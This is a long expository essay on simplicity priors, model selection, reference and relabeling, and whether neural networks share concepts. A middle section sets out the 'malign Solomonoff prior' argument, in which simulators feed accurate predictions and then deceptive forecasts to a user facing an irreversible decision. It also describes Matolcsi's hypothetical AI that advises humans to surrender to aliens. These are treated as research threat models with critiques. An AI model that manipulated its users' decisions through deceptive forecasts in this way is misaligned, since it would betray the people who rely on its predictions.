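Statisticians face the same conflict between fit and simplicity when they choose among models with different numbers of adjustable parameters. Two common scores start from the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the data when its parameters are set to fit as well as possible. For each parameter, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) subtracts 1, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) subtracts half the natural logarithm of the number of observations, which is 2.3 for 100 observations and 4.6 for 10,000.

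AIC estimates how accurately a fitted model will predict new data from the same source. In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used it to explain why scientists should care about simplicity. They argued that simpler theories often predict more accurately because they have fewer parameters to adjust to the noise in the data. This can give someone a reason to use a simple theory even if they think it is false.

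Forster and Sober also raised a problem for this kind of reasoning. Once the data are in, someone can present a single complicated curve that passes through every point as a model with no adjustable parameters, and it gets no penalty. Sterkenburg replies that the guarantees in his own version cover only classes chosen before the data arrive, so they don't support a curve made to fit afterward.

A false model can predict better than a true one. Suppose measurements vary around a mean of 0.005 with a standard deviation of 1. One model falsely sets the mean to zero, and another estimates it from the data. With 10,000 measurements, the second model's estimate has an expected squared error of 1/10,000. The false model's squared error is 0.005², a quarter as much. Kelly remarks that even someone who had received the true theory from God might prefer an oversimplified one for making predictions.

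BIC is better suited to finding the true model. If one of the candidates is true, the probability that BIC picks it approaches one as the data grow. If several contain the truth, it picks the one with the fewest parameters. Kelly describes using BIC to determine which of two unknown means are zero, when their true values are 0.05 and 0.005. After about 200 observations, BIC fairly strongly favors the model in which both are zero. By about 30,000 it has detected the larger mean, and it needs millions to detect the smaller one. As the data grow, it therefore picks theories in order of increasing complexity, as Kelly's account of efficiency requires.

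The next table compares the two criteria in the earlier case with a single mean, using 10,000 observations. Each criterion selects either a model that fixes the mean at zero or one that leaves it free. Errors are in units of 1/10,000, so always leaving the mean free would give an error of 1.

| True mean | Criterion | Chance of picking the right model | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | AIC | 84% | 0.57 |
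| 0 | BIC | 99.8% | 0.03 |
| 0.02 | AIC | 72% | 1.6 |
| 0.02 | BIC | 15% | 3.8 |

BIC is much better than AIC when the mean is exactly zero, and much worse when the mean is small but not zero. When the mean is zero, AIC chooses the wrong model about 16 percent of the time, however large the sample. But AIC's expected error is always less than twice the error of estimating the mean from the data. BIC's worst-case error, relative to the same standard, grows without limit as the sample grows.

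No choice of penalty can make a rule both certain to identify the true model in the long run and as accurate as possible in the worst case. With N observations, a mean of h/√N is hard to distinguish from zero for any fixed h. So if a rule becomes certain to choose "zero" when the mean is zero, it must also become certain to choose it when the mean is h/√N. Its squared error is then about h²/N, compared with 1/N for estimating the mean from the data. Because h can be as large as you like, the ratio between these errors has no upper limit. Yuhong Yang proved a much more general version of this result in 2005.

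BIC's guarantee of identifying the true model is also limited to the probabilities that a model gives to the data, which are the same for models A and B of the vault. Suppose B has one extra parameter, for the time at which the thieves took the diamond. This parameter doesn't affect the picture, so B never fits better than A, and their scores differ only by the penalty for the extra parameter. The penalty is about 5 bits after 1,000 frames and 10 bits after a million. BIC's preference for A therefore keeps growing as the video runs, even if the diamond is stolen, whereas a simplicity prior's preference stays fixed.

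## Can the simplest model predict perfectly and describe the wrong world?

Philosophers call two theories empirically equivalent if they agree about everything anyone could observe. Models A and B of the vault don't quite meet this standard, because someone with a key could open the vault and look.

Isaac Newton's physics contains a stricter case. Newton believed in absolute space, so in his view the solar system had to have a definite speed through it, possibly zero. But his laws imply that mechanical experiments come out the same at any constant velocity, so "the center of the solar system is at rest" and "it drifts at five meters a second" are empirically equivalent within his theory. Newton assumed that it was at rest. A simplicity prior would also favor rest, because zero takes fewer bits to state than a velocity with many digits. If absolute space existed, that choice could easily be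 false, and no measurement of motion would ever reveal the mistake. The prior would favor a theory without absolute velocity even more, because that theory has no such value to state.

### When only the prior can choose

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen regards simplicity as a practical virtue. A simple theory is easier to teach and calculate with, which gives scientists a reason to use it but no reason to think it true. On his view, someone who accepts a theory need only believe that it is right about everything observable. Probability theory supports this caution up to a point. A true theory must be right about everything observable, so a theory is always at least as likely to be right about the observable as it is to be true. Someone who also believes in absolute rest risks an extra error without getting better predictions.

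Scientific realists, who think successful theories are probably at least roughly true of unobservable things too, reply that van Fraassen also needs simplicity as evidence. A person who expects emeralds to stay green, and not turn blue in 2050, treats the simpler hypothesis as more likely to be true, not just easier to remember. Realists ask why simplicity should be evidence about emeralds that nobody has seen yet, but not about electrons, which nobody can see.

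The realists are right that prediction requires a prior. But while a learner with a bad prior about emeralds will eventually see blue ones and change its predictions, with Solomonoff's bound limiting its error, nothing will ever correct a bad prior about absolute velocity.

Realists can also point to cases, such as germs, where people inferred something hidden and later saw it. An owner who opens a few hundred vaults and finds the diamond almost every time has evidence of this kind for A. (Van Fraassen could accept it, since he counts a thing as observable if a person in the right place could see it unaided.) But this evidence supports A by showing that theft is rare, so it would favor A even in a language that gave A the longer description.

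### Making a false theory come true

A learner can also be wrong about what its model refers to. Hilary Putnam asked what makes a theory's words refer to one set of things and not another. In his simplest argument, he reassigns all the words at once. PhilArchive's *The Model-Theoretic Argument* gives an example in which "cat" applies to "cats*", which might be cherries, instead of to cats.

Suppose that in the sentence "the diamond is on the pedestal," "the diamond" refers to the guards' kettle, "the pedestal" refers to the moon, and "on" refers to a new relation, which the kettle bears to the moon exactly when the diamond is on the pedestal. The sentence is now about the kettle and the moon, but it is true in the same circumstances as before. If every object gets a stand-in like this, every sentence in the language keeps its truth value.

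Putnam also had a stronger argument, that even a false theory can be made true by reinterpreting its words, as long as it is consistent. The argument uses a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1930. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Completeness Theorem* explains, every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all," "some" and "not," has a model, which is a collection of objects and a reference for each word that together make all the sentences true. If the world contains enough objects, we can match each object in the model with one in the world, and the theory comes out true of the world. The guards' belief during the robbery that the diamond is on its pedestal would then be true, with "diamond" perhaps referring to a hinge on the vault door.

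Requiring the theory to fit all the observations doesn't prevent this, because the words for observations can keep their usual references while the others change. Putnam's *Models and Reality* (1980) applies a related theorem to mathematics. If a first-order theory in a countable language has a model, it has one with no more objects than there are whole numbers. So even a theory that seems to describe a larger infinity, such as the real numbers, can be read as describing a collection no larger than the whole numbers.

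Putnam found it absurd that "cat" might really mean cherries, and he took this absurdity as a refutation of metaphysical realism. Metaphysical realism is the view that the world is a certain way whatever we think, so even a theory that passes every possible test could be false. If any such theory can be made true by changing what its words refer to, a realist has to explain what makes that change wrong.

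The mathematician Max Newman raised a similar problem in 1928. Bertrand Russell held at the time that physics reveals only the structure of the unobserved world, meaning that some things stand in some relations with a certain pattern. Newman replied that any collection of things has every structure that its size allows. Suppose a theory is only that some relation arranges seven objects like a family tree, with one grandparent, two parents and four children. Any seven spoons fit this theory, because we can list which spoon counts as the parent of which, and that list is a relation with the right pattern. We therefore can't learn anything from a claim about pure structure except how many things there are. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

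Newman's objection explains why Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require a simple readout in their definition of a world model. With a complicated enough readout, any network with enough distinct internal states would contain a model of tic-tac-toe.

### What a relabeling costs

Many philosophers answer Putnam by saying that causes fix reference. "Diamond" refers to diamonds because diamonds, and not hinges, lead people to use the word. Putnam replied that this only adds another sentence to the theory, and that the word "cause" is as open to reinterpretation as the rest. David Lewis objected that the proposal requires a reading to respect the actual causes, not to make a sentence containing the word "cause" true.

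Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, accepts that people can fix the reference of a few new words by using them in a theory, as long as their other words already have fairly definite referents. For example, a doctor can introduce "virus" as whatever causes a certain set of symptoms. The method fails if someone applies it to a whole language at once, because no old words are left to fix what the new ones refer to.

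Lewis's solution was that some things are better suited than others to be what words refer to. Most collections are miscellaneous, such as three forks, the moon and every second cherry. Only a small minority are "carved at the joints," meaning that their boundaries follow real similarities in nature. Suitability comes in degrees, so Lewis's solution leaves some uncertainty about reference, but it rules out crazy readings. Van Fraassen (1997), in an article also titled *Putnam's Paradox*, calls this position "anti-nominalism" because it holds that classes are real and that they divide into natural and arbitrary ones.

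A simplicity prior gives a version of Lewis's reply that can be measured in bits. Suppose a theory has a name for each of 1,000 objects. The names can be paired with the objects in 1,000! ways (1 × 2 × 3 × … × 1,000), so specifying an arbitrary pairing takes log₂(1,000!), or about 8,529 bits. If the intended reading needs no extra bits, the prior favors it over a typical scrambled reading by about 2⁸⁵²⁹ to 1.

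Some relabelings take far fewer bits to specify. There are 499,500 pairs of objects, so specifying which two names to swap takes only about 19 bits. If the diamond has a glass copy, swapping those two names could matter more to the owner than scrambling all the others. Any particular swap has about one half-millionth of the intended reading's prior weight, but there are about half a million swaps, so together they would weigh about as much as the intended reading. If it takes five more bits to state that a swap has happened, their combined weight falls to 1/32 of the intended reading's. A relabeling can even change all 1,000 references using only the few bits needed to state a rule such as "Shift each name one place down the list."

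A more basic difficulty is the assumption that the intended reading takes no bits to specify. That is true only if the description language already lists the names and the objects in matching order. If the language listed the objects in a scrambled order, the corresponding scrambled reading would take no bits, and the intended one would typically take about 8,529. Similarly, the description of a cat is short in a language with a word for cats and long in one built around cats*. Lewis thought that nature supplies the right categories, but a simplicity prior has only its language, and someone has to choose a language that fits those categories. Theorems on when two learners must share latent variables may show how much depends on that choice.

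People can avoid the puzzle when they use their own words. A speaker can't sensibly wonder whether her word "cat" refers to cats, because she has to use the word to ask. But this doesn't help someone interpreting another learner's model, such as a neural network whose internal states allow scrambled readings.

### Reasoners inside a short program

A relabeling doesn't change any of a model's predictions. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano described a different problem, in which a simplicity prior chooses a false model that predicts well for a long time and then makes predictions intended to mislead its user. For this reason, he called the universal prior, which Solomonoff induction uses, "malign". *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in detail.

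Solomonoff's prior penalizes programs for length but not running time, so a short program can compute the entire history of a universe. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off depending on how many of their neighbors are on. Programmers have written it in as few as six bytes. Xu counts about four of these as real information, then adds eight for a starting pattern that might lead to intelligent life and two for a rule that reads out one cell at regular intervals. Xu estimates the total at roughly 16 bytes (128 bits), with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

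Suppose such a universe produces beings who plan how to reach their goals. They may discover that their physics is simple and infer that their universe carries a lot of weight in other people's simplicity priors. They could then work out which cells an outside program would probably read, and take control of those cells. If they simulated other worlds, they might find someone using the prior to make an important decision, and write that person's observations into the cells. Their universe would then predict the observations as well as the true theory does, and gain weight. When the decision came, they could write a false forecast into the cells. Xu imagines someone asking which computer program to run next, and the simulators getting that person to run one that serves the simulators' goals.

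Xu argues that a program needs no extra bits to switch from correct to misleading predictions after a million steps, because the simulators decide to make the switch and their decision follows from the physics.

The simplicity prior favors the simulators' model only if describing their universe takes fewer bits than they save in locating the source of the observations. In the vault, model A takes 100 bits, which specify both the laws of physics and the position of one camera. Model C is a universe of simulators who send out observations from other worlds. If they gave each possible source of observations the same weight as the prior does, picking out this camera from their list would also take 100 bits, and C would be longer than A by the number of bits needed to describe the simulators' universe. But they only care about places where someone uses a simplicity prior to make decisions. If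 leaving out everywhere else removes all but one part in 2³⁵ of the total weight, picking out the camera takes only 65 bits. If the simulators' universe takes 30 bits to describe, C takes 95 bits in total, and the prior favors C over A by 32 to 1. If it takes 128 bits, C takes 193 bits and has negligible weight.

Xu's figures leave the result unclear. Xu guesses that between one world in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that gives the simulators' universe a short description, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. Ignoring all other worlds and decisions saves 30 to 40 bits, much less than 128. Xu also estimates that it takes at least a megabyte to specify that someone is using the prior for an important decision, which the simulators don't have to specify because they look only for such cases.

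A megabyte is probably far too high an estimate of the saving. A program that generates our universe needs only about 290 more bits to pick out one cubic centimeter of the part we can observe, and about 60 more to pick out one second of its history. Turning the physics at that spot into a stream of pixels takes some further bits. The simulators can't save more bits than that program uses for these steps, so on this estimate they would save hundreds of bits, not millions. That could still be more than the number of bits needed to specify their universe.

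### Could the simulators do it?

The simulators would have trouble knowing which parts of their universe count as output, because nothing inside it reveals this. For every program that prints a 1 when a certain cell is on, another of the same length prints a 0 instead. Simulators who guess wrong have no influence. Christiano replies that they could send signals in many ways at once. He adds that the program that models the true world has the same problem, since very few readout rules pick up any particular camera.

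They would also need a reason to try, since simulating other worlds takes computing power they could use for things they value in their own. Xu answers that the amount needed is roughly fixed and that there may be very many worlds to influence. Civilizations with opposite goals might cancel each other out, but Xu thinks the simplest one could dominate because each extra bit of description halves a universe's weight.

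The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?*, raises a more serious difficulty. Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable, so nobody in a computable universe can use it, and the simulators can't simulate anyone who does. They can study only people who use practical approximations. But a practical method has to favor programs that finish quickly, and a program that runs through the whole history of a universe before producing an answer is extremely slow. The simulators therefore can't influence the practical methods they are able to study, and they can't work out how to use the influence they have over the exact prior.

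One reply in the comments on nostalgebraist's article is that an expert who advises a government can guess how officials choose whom to trust without simulating the government. The simulators might also get by with rough knowledge. In principle they could, but they would need to match a particular person's observations bit by bit, which takes much more than a general idea of how people choose their advisers.

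A speed prior explicitly favors fast programs by adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A simulation that took 10¹⁰⁰ steps would add 332 bits, more than the simulators are likely to save in program length. But an exact simulation of our own universe would incur a similar penalty. A commenter on Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025) notes that time limits usually exclude our universe as a hypothesis, so the remaining programs needn't correspond to scientific theories at all. A learner with a speed prior might be safer from simulators because it used a fast approximation that described no world correctly.

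Solomonoff's error bound limits the simulators' influence but doesn't remove it. Each bad forecast lowers their program's weight, so they can't mislead anyone indefinitely, but they could wait to make the errors the bound allows until someone faces an irreversible decision. The bound also doesn't cover a world that responds to the forecasts of an exact Solomonoff predictor, because no program can compute such a world.

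### The argument without Solomonoff

Wyeth at first rejected the argument because he thought a learner should take seriously any real chance that it is in a simulation. He changed his mind because Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it is running on a computer. Under its prior, the observations could come from inside a star or a cloud of dust. A theory without simulators needs extra bits to specify that they come from a thinking being or a robot, whereas a theory in which simulators care only about decision-makers already contains much of that information. Wyeth compares this to arguing that, because it is surprising to be a thinking being and not a rock, someone who cares about thinking beings probably made the universe.

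The argument still depends on strong assumptions. The simulators' universe has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and supply a great deal of computing power, and its inhabitants have to care about universes they will never visit. Wyeth guesses that the prior is not malign in practice.

The researcher Vanessa Kosoy, whom Filan interviewed about malign priors in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), thinks the problem is broader. In a review of Xu's article, she attributes it to hypotheses that refer directly to the learner's own observations. A theory of physics then needs a bridge rule, which connects events in the world to what the learner's sensors record. The true theory needs a complicated bridge rule, and simulators can avoid most of that added complexity by producing the observations themselves. Kosoy argues that any sufficiently powerful learner that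 prefers simple explanations and models the world this way is vulnerable. Her own theory does not use bridge rules, which would remove the simulators' largest advantage but would not rule out every hypothesis that contains simulators.

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, argues that the problem doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction. In his example, humanity has built an AI that always tries to predict the most likely result of a decision. Humanity asks it whether the president will be happier in ten years if humanity fights an alien civilization or gives in to its demands. The AI reasons that simulating an AI at such a moment takes little compute, so simulated copies may greatly outnumber the real one. It also infers that the simulators probably share the aliens' values and would show it a satisfied president if it told the humans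 to give in. It therefore predicts that giving in will please the president, and the real humans surrender. The number of copies makes the simulation hypothesis likely, as a short description does in the original argument.

Matolcsi's remedy is to weigh each possibility by how much depends on it. Suppose the simulated copies outnumber the real AI by a million to one, but a billion times as much depends on the real decision. The real case then counts for 1,000 times as much as all the simulations together, and the humans should act as if they are in it. This weighting protects the decision but doesn't correct the AI's world model, which still assigns nearly all of its probability to simulations. Like Xu and Wyeth, Matolcsi doubts that the argument matters much in practice, at least for now.

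When observations can't distinguish between world models, a simplicity prior protects a learner from mistakes that take many bits to state, such as an arbitrary scramble of 1,000 names. It gives much less protection against mistakes that take few bits, such as a single swapped pair or ten bits' worth of replayed footage. Even an elaborate deception can take few bits to state, because the program only has to specify the rules that produce the deceivers, not what they do afterward.

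## Do different compact models of the same world share concepts?

Putnam's scrambled readings would be less worrying if any two good models of the same data had to share their latent variables. People could then translate a neural network's concepts into their own, regardless of the language used to describe the network. Two mathematical theories give conditions under which models must share concepts, and researchers have also compared the internal states of real networks.

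### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some data but may explain the data with different latent variables. The data come in at least two parts. Each learner's latent has to account for everything the parts have in common, so that once you know the latent, seeing one part doesn't help you predict another. This condition is called mediation. A latent satisfies redundancy if you can work out its value from any one part alone. A latent that meets both conditions is called a natural latent.

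Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90 percent of the time and one that lands heads 10 percent of the time. Alice draws a coin and flips it twenty times. She treats the first ten flips and the last ten as the two parts, and her latent is the kind of coin. Mediation holds exactly, because the flips are independent once you know the kind. Redundancy holds almost exactly, because ten flips reduce the uncertainty about the kind from one bit to an average of 0.0027 bits. Ten flips split five-five, which would leave the kind undetermined, only about once in 670 times.

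In Bob's odd model of the same flips, the latent is the complete list of the first ten results, which he uses to predict the last ten. He makes the same predictions as Alice, and his latent also satisfies mediation, because someone who has the list learns nothing more about the first ten flips from the last ten. Yet anyone can find Alice's concept in his model by counting the heads on the list.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice has a natural latent, then any latent Bob could use that satisfies mediation determines hers. In the coin example, each batch reveals the kind of coin. If Bob's latent didn't determine the kind, the first batch would give Bob information about the second that his latent didn't, which mediation rules out.

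The theorem also covers conditions that hold only approximately:

uncertainty about Alice's latent, given Bob's ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Here ε_med is the number of bits of information that one part still gives about the other when you know Bob's latent, and ε_red is the uncertainty about Alice's latent when you know only one part. With batches of ten flips and exact mediation, the limit is 0.0054 bits. If each part were a single flip, ε_red would be 0.47 bits and the limit 0.94 bits, which is almost useless because the kind of coin has only one bit of uncertainty. The limit would be just as useless if Bob had no latent and looked up the probability of every sequence of twenty flips in a table, because the batches would then share nearly one bit of information that no latent explained.

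The converse also holds. If Alice's latent satisfies mediation, it must also satisfy redundancy for her to be sure of finding it in Bob's model, whichever permitted latent he uses. Bob might use either the first or the second part of the data as his latent, so each part alone must determine Alice's latent.

A natural latent is compact in the sense that it contains the least information of any latent that satisfies mediation. Bob's list carries about 5.7 bits, while the kind of coin carries one. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect systems that must pass information through a narrow channel to represent natural latents often. This tendency is plausible, but they don't prove it, and a latent that carries little information may still need a long description.

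When data comes in many small parts, a looser version of redundancy requires only that you can recover the latent after removing any one part. The bias of a die roughly meets it over 1,000 rolls, since any 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate. But the error bound gets worse as the number of parts grows, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the rolls as two batches of 500.

Another example is a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, flipped in two batches of 1,000. Neither batch reveals the exact bias, but both nearly always have the same majority. Seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority. By the theorem, any latent that makes the batches independent determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. The guarantee gets weaker for finer questions about the bias, because the two batches agree less often on the answers.

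Many data sets have no useful natural latent. The heights of fathers and sons are correlated, but no feature of a father's height determines any feature of his son's. Alice might explain the correlation by a hidden factor that both inherit, while Bob uses the father's height itself as his latent. Their models can make identical predictions even though Bob's latent doesn't determine the value of Alice's factor.

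The theorem also assumes that learners make exactly the same predictions, which real learners seldom do. In the LessWrong forum discussion of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the guarantee can fail when predictions agree only approximately, although they say that a version based on Solomonoff's theory avoids this. They also withdrew a proof that would have extended the result to latents that each part of the data determines only up to some randomness.

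When the theorem applies, it rules out Putnam's scrambles. Each value of a natural latent goes with different data, so even if Bob calls the two kinds of coin "cherry" and "moon," we can match his labels to Alice's by checking which kind lands mostly heads.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers models with many latent variables. In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) contrasts it with ordinary compression, which makes a whole file as short as possible but may force people to unpack it before they can look anything up. Condensation minimizes how much someone has to read to answer questions about the data.

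Demski imagines an information desk with a shelf of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it is relevant to. When a visitor asks one or more questions, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The score is the total amount of text fetched, so lower is better. The notebooks stand for latent variables, and a notebook with several tags holds what the answers to those questions have in common.

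*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example with three words. One coin toss picks the topic, animals or tools. Three more tosses pick the words, each of which is "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The three words contain four bits of information. The table compares four ways of storing them by the number of bits the clerk has to read.

| Storage | To learn word 1 | To learn words 1 and 2 | To learn all three |
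|---|---|---|---|
| One compressed file | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A notebook for each word | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic tagged for all three words, plus one bit per word | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic tagged for words 2 and 3 only, with word 1 in full | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| *Information in the answer* | *2* | *3* | *4* |

A condensation is perfect if the clerk never reads more bits than the answers contain, whatever the visitor asks. Under this score, a specialized notebook can rely on a more general one that the clerk always fetches with it, as a book on fluid mechanics can assume differential equations. Only the third arrangement is perfect, but it takes four bits to store, the same as the compressed file. A prior that counts only total length therefore does not favor the arrangement with a separate concept for the topic.

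Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations for the same questions must correspond. For any set of tags, the notebooks that carry at least those tags in one condensation determine the notebooks that do so in the other, and vice versa. If the condensations are only nearly perfect, they correspond approximately.

Individual latents may still differ between two good systems. *Research Directions in Condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes conditions under which they match one to one. One condition is that no two latents in a system bear on nearly the same questions. Without it, a few latents in one system together determine each latent in the other. In a picture of a tree, for example, one latent might give the tree's position and another the shape of a branch. The two are easy to separate if the branch is much smaller than the tree, but if it is nearly as large, two good models may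 divide the information differently.

Perfect condensation also needs a kind of redundancy, because each shared latent must be recoverable from any one of the answers it bears on. Suppose we replace "dog" and "hammer" with "crane," which is both a bird and a machine. A word then carries only 1.5 bits, but a clerk who fetches the topic notebook still reads two bits. No arrangement of notebooks is perfect for these words, so Eisenstat's exact result doesn't apply.

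Kirchner tried the score on features from small language models, including GPT-2 small. One method for getting features, a sparse autoencoder, splits a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. On artificial data with seven built-in concepts, its features got 86 percent of the way to the best possible score. On the openings of children's stories, they still did better than the alternatives, but by a smaller margin. On random passages from the web, no method did noticeably better than storing each word separately. Kirchner hasn't tested whether two systems with good scores find the same concepts, which is the subject of Eisenstat's theorem.

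Neither theory depends on a programming language, so neither has the simplicity prior's difficulty with languages that list things in a scrambled order. But learners still have to agree on how to divide the data into parts or questions. For example, if you cut a recording of someone talking into stretches of time, the pieces mostly share the speaker's voice, whereas its high and low frequencies mostly share the timing of the syllables. Two learners who divide the recording differently may end up with different concepts, and the theorems don't determine which division is right.

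### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and captions are two kinds of shadow cast by the same world.

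They offered several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so networks that learn more tasks have fewer options. Larger networks can also express more, which makes them more likely to reach the best representation if there is one. Another reason is simplicity bias, which *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes as a tendency of deep networks to settle on structurally simple representations. If many representations fit the data but every network favors the simplest, the networks should end up with similar ones.

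Huh and colleagues compared networks by which inputs each one represents similarly, because each network has its own internal coordinates and the numbers can't be compared directly. They gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to a vision model and the pictures' captions to a language model. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that the vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that the language model represented most similarly. The alignment score is the average share of picture-caption pairs that the two lists have in common. Language models that were better at predicting text had higher scores, and so did better vision models. Among 78 vision models compared with one another, the most capable were also the most alike.

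Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the size of a network can inflate scores like these. On measures that compare the whole pattern of similarities among all the items, even unrelated representations look somewhat alike if they have many dimensions and the sample is small. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to get a high score by chance.

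To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, repeated the comparison many times, and counted only the similarity that exceeded nearly all the shuffled results. On a standard measure of the whole pattern, the correlation between a language model's ability and its alignment with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On the measure based on neighbors, it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which things they place near each other, but not in the distances between them.

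Even this agreement is coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with far more items to choose neighbors from. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5 percent of their ten nearest neighbors when there were 1,024 items, but 0.8 percent when there were 15 million, which is still far above chance. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models showed no such drop.

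In a small collection, a picture of a car may have the same nearest neighbor in both models because there is only one other car. In a huge collection, the vision model's nearest neighbor is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbors in proportion to the collection, always using the closest 1 percent, agreement held steady. The original test's ten neighbors were also about the closest 1 percent, so the agreement that survived Gröger's correction is probably coarse too. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

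They also found that the trend levels off for recent language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that it continues if the captions are clean and informative enough. The two studies differ more on the trend than on how much the models agree, since the second also finds that vision and language models agree much less with each other than models of the same kind do.

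Using several captions for each picture lowered the score in Koepke's tests, but *Many to Many Yet Convergent* (2025) got stronger alignment by averaging the representations of several pictures and several captions of one concept. This fits the idea that the models share broad categories, because averaging many pictures of cars removes each car's pose and color, the details on which the models disagree.

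*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a form of the hypothesis for networks that learn by predicting the representation of one view of a thing from another view. If pictures and text depict the same world, and the training pairs relate the same states of it, the networks' representations must be the same up to a rotation. Ordinary captions only partly meet this condition. A language model can't learn a car's pose from a caption that doesn't mention it, just as touch can convey shapes but not colors. Huh and colleagues pointed out this limitation themselves.

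### From shared concepts to true ones

Huh and colleagues distinguish between whether networks represent the world in the same way and whether that shared representation reflects reality. Their alignment scores measure only how similar the networks' representations are. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have no consensus yet on what the networks are converging to.

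*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* calls representations statistically identifiable if a new training run produces the same ones, and structurally identifiable if they match an unobserved ground truth. If ten networks learned only from the vault's video, their representations might match each other but not the actual state of the vault during a robbery hidden by replayed footage.

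Shared data can produce this kind of agreement, as when witnesses copy one another. Even pictures and captions aren't independent sources, because caption writers have usually seen the picture. A network that groups things the way caption writers do may have learned how people classify the world. That classification is useful for translation but could include people's mistakes.

If networks converge because they all prefer simple representations, their agreement is weaker evidence of truth, since they would also converge when the simplest representation is false. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* also describes a rival explanation, that each network encodes a model of the world it learns from. Agreement would then be better evidence about the world. Alignment scores can't separate the two explanations, since good networks would be alike under either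 one.

The theorems on natural latents and condensation don't assume that either learner is right. Mediation, for instance, only has to hold in the learners' own models. But if their predictions are accurate, a natural latent is at least a real pattern in the data, because separate parts of the data each reveal the same value. This may help explain which parts of a theory survive when scientists replace it. For example, when physicists gave up the ether, whose state they had never been able to measure, they kept wavelengths, which they could measure at two places in a beam of light with the same result.

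No frame of the vault's video shows whether the picture is live, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that another model will represent whether it is live. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Natural Latents* described this as the remaining challenge, since people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't reveal.

More observations could help. Suppose Alice's model also predicts the reading of a scale under the pedestal and what a guard would see on opening the door. Either observation would reveal whether the diamond is there, and knowing whether it is there would explain why the two agree. The diamond's presence is then a natural latent over the two observations, and Bob's model must contain it if he makes the same predictions about both and has a latent that explains their agreement. But if nobody ever reads the scale or opens the door, his predictions may differ from Alice's.

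## Do trained neural networks prefer truth to consistent falsehood?

Training a neural network usually works as if the network had a simplicity prior, even though nobody explicitly gives it one. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. They can test whether it favors truth by training networks on a mixture of true and false statements and checking which statements the networks learn to assign higher probability.

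### Simplicity bias

Large networks often have far more adjustable parameters than training examples, so an enormous number of functions fit the examples perfectly. Nearly all of these functions predict new cases badly. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) argue that simplicity bias helps explain why training seldom produces one that predicts badly.

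The researchers studied small networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. When they set a network's parameters at random, the probability of getting a given function roughly halved for each extra bit in a compressed description of its outputs. The number of functions doubles with each extra bit, so the network was about as likely to produce a function at one level of complexity as at another.

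To test whether the bias matters, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by drawing the starting parameters from a wider range. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average one, but this was too little to offset the huge number of complex functions. They trained networks with the original and the weakened bias on 64 of the inputs until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. The networks with the weakened bias did much worse when the correct function was simple, and both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

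The function that the strongly biased networks learned most often was typically simpler than the correct one. Simplicity bias therefore helps a network learn the true function when that function is simple, but otherwise tends to make it learn one that is too simple.

More data can lead a network to learn a more complex rule. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats training as a search for the shortest two-part description of a rule and the data. For a network learning to tell cows from camels in pictures where most cows stand on grass, a rule about grass might take 100 bits and leave 0.3 bits of uncertainty per picture, while a rule about the animal's shape might take 1,000 bits and leave 0.1. The grass rule gives the shorter total for 1,000 pictures, at 400 bits against 1,100, but the shape rule gives the shorter total for 10,000, at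 2,000 bits against 3,100. On a partly artificial benchmark, networks switched from simple shortcuts to complex features in the same order as an ideal two-part compressor.

If every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, the grass rule would determine every label, and adding more pictures would never justify the longer rule. Training pushes a network to drop a shortcut only if the shortcut sometimes fails on the training pictures.

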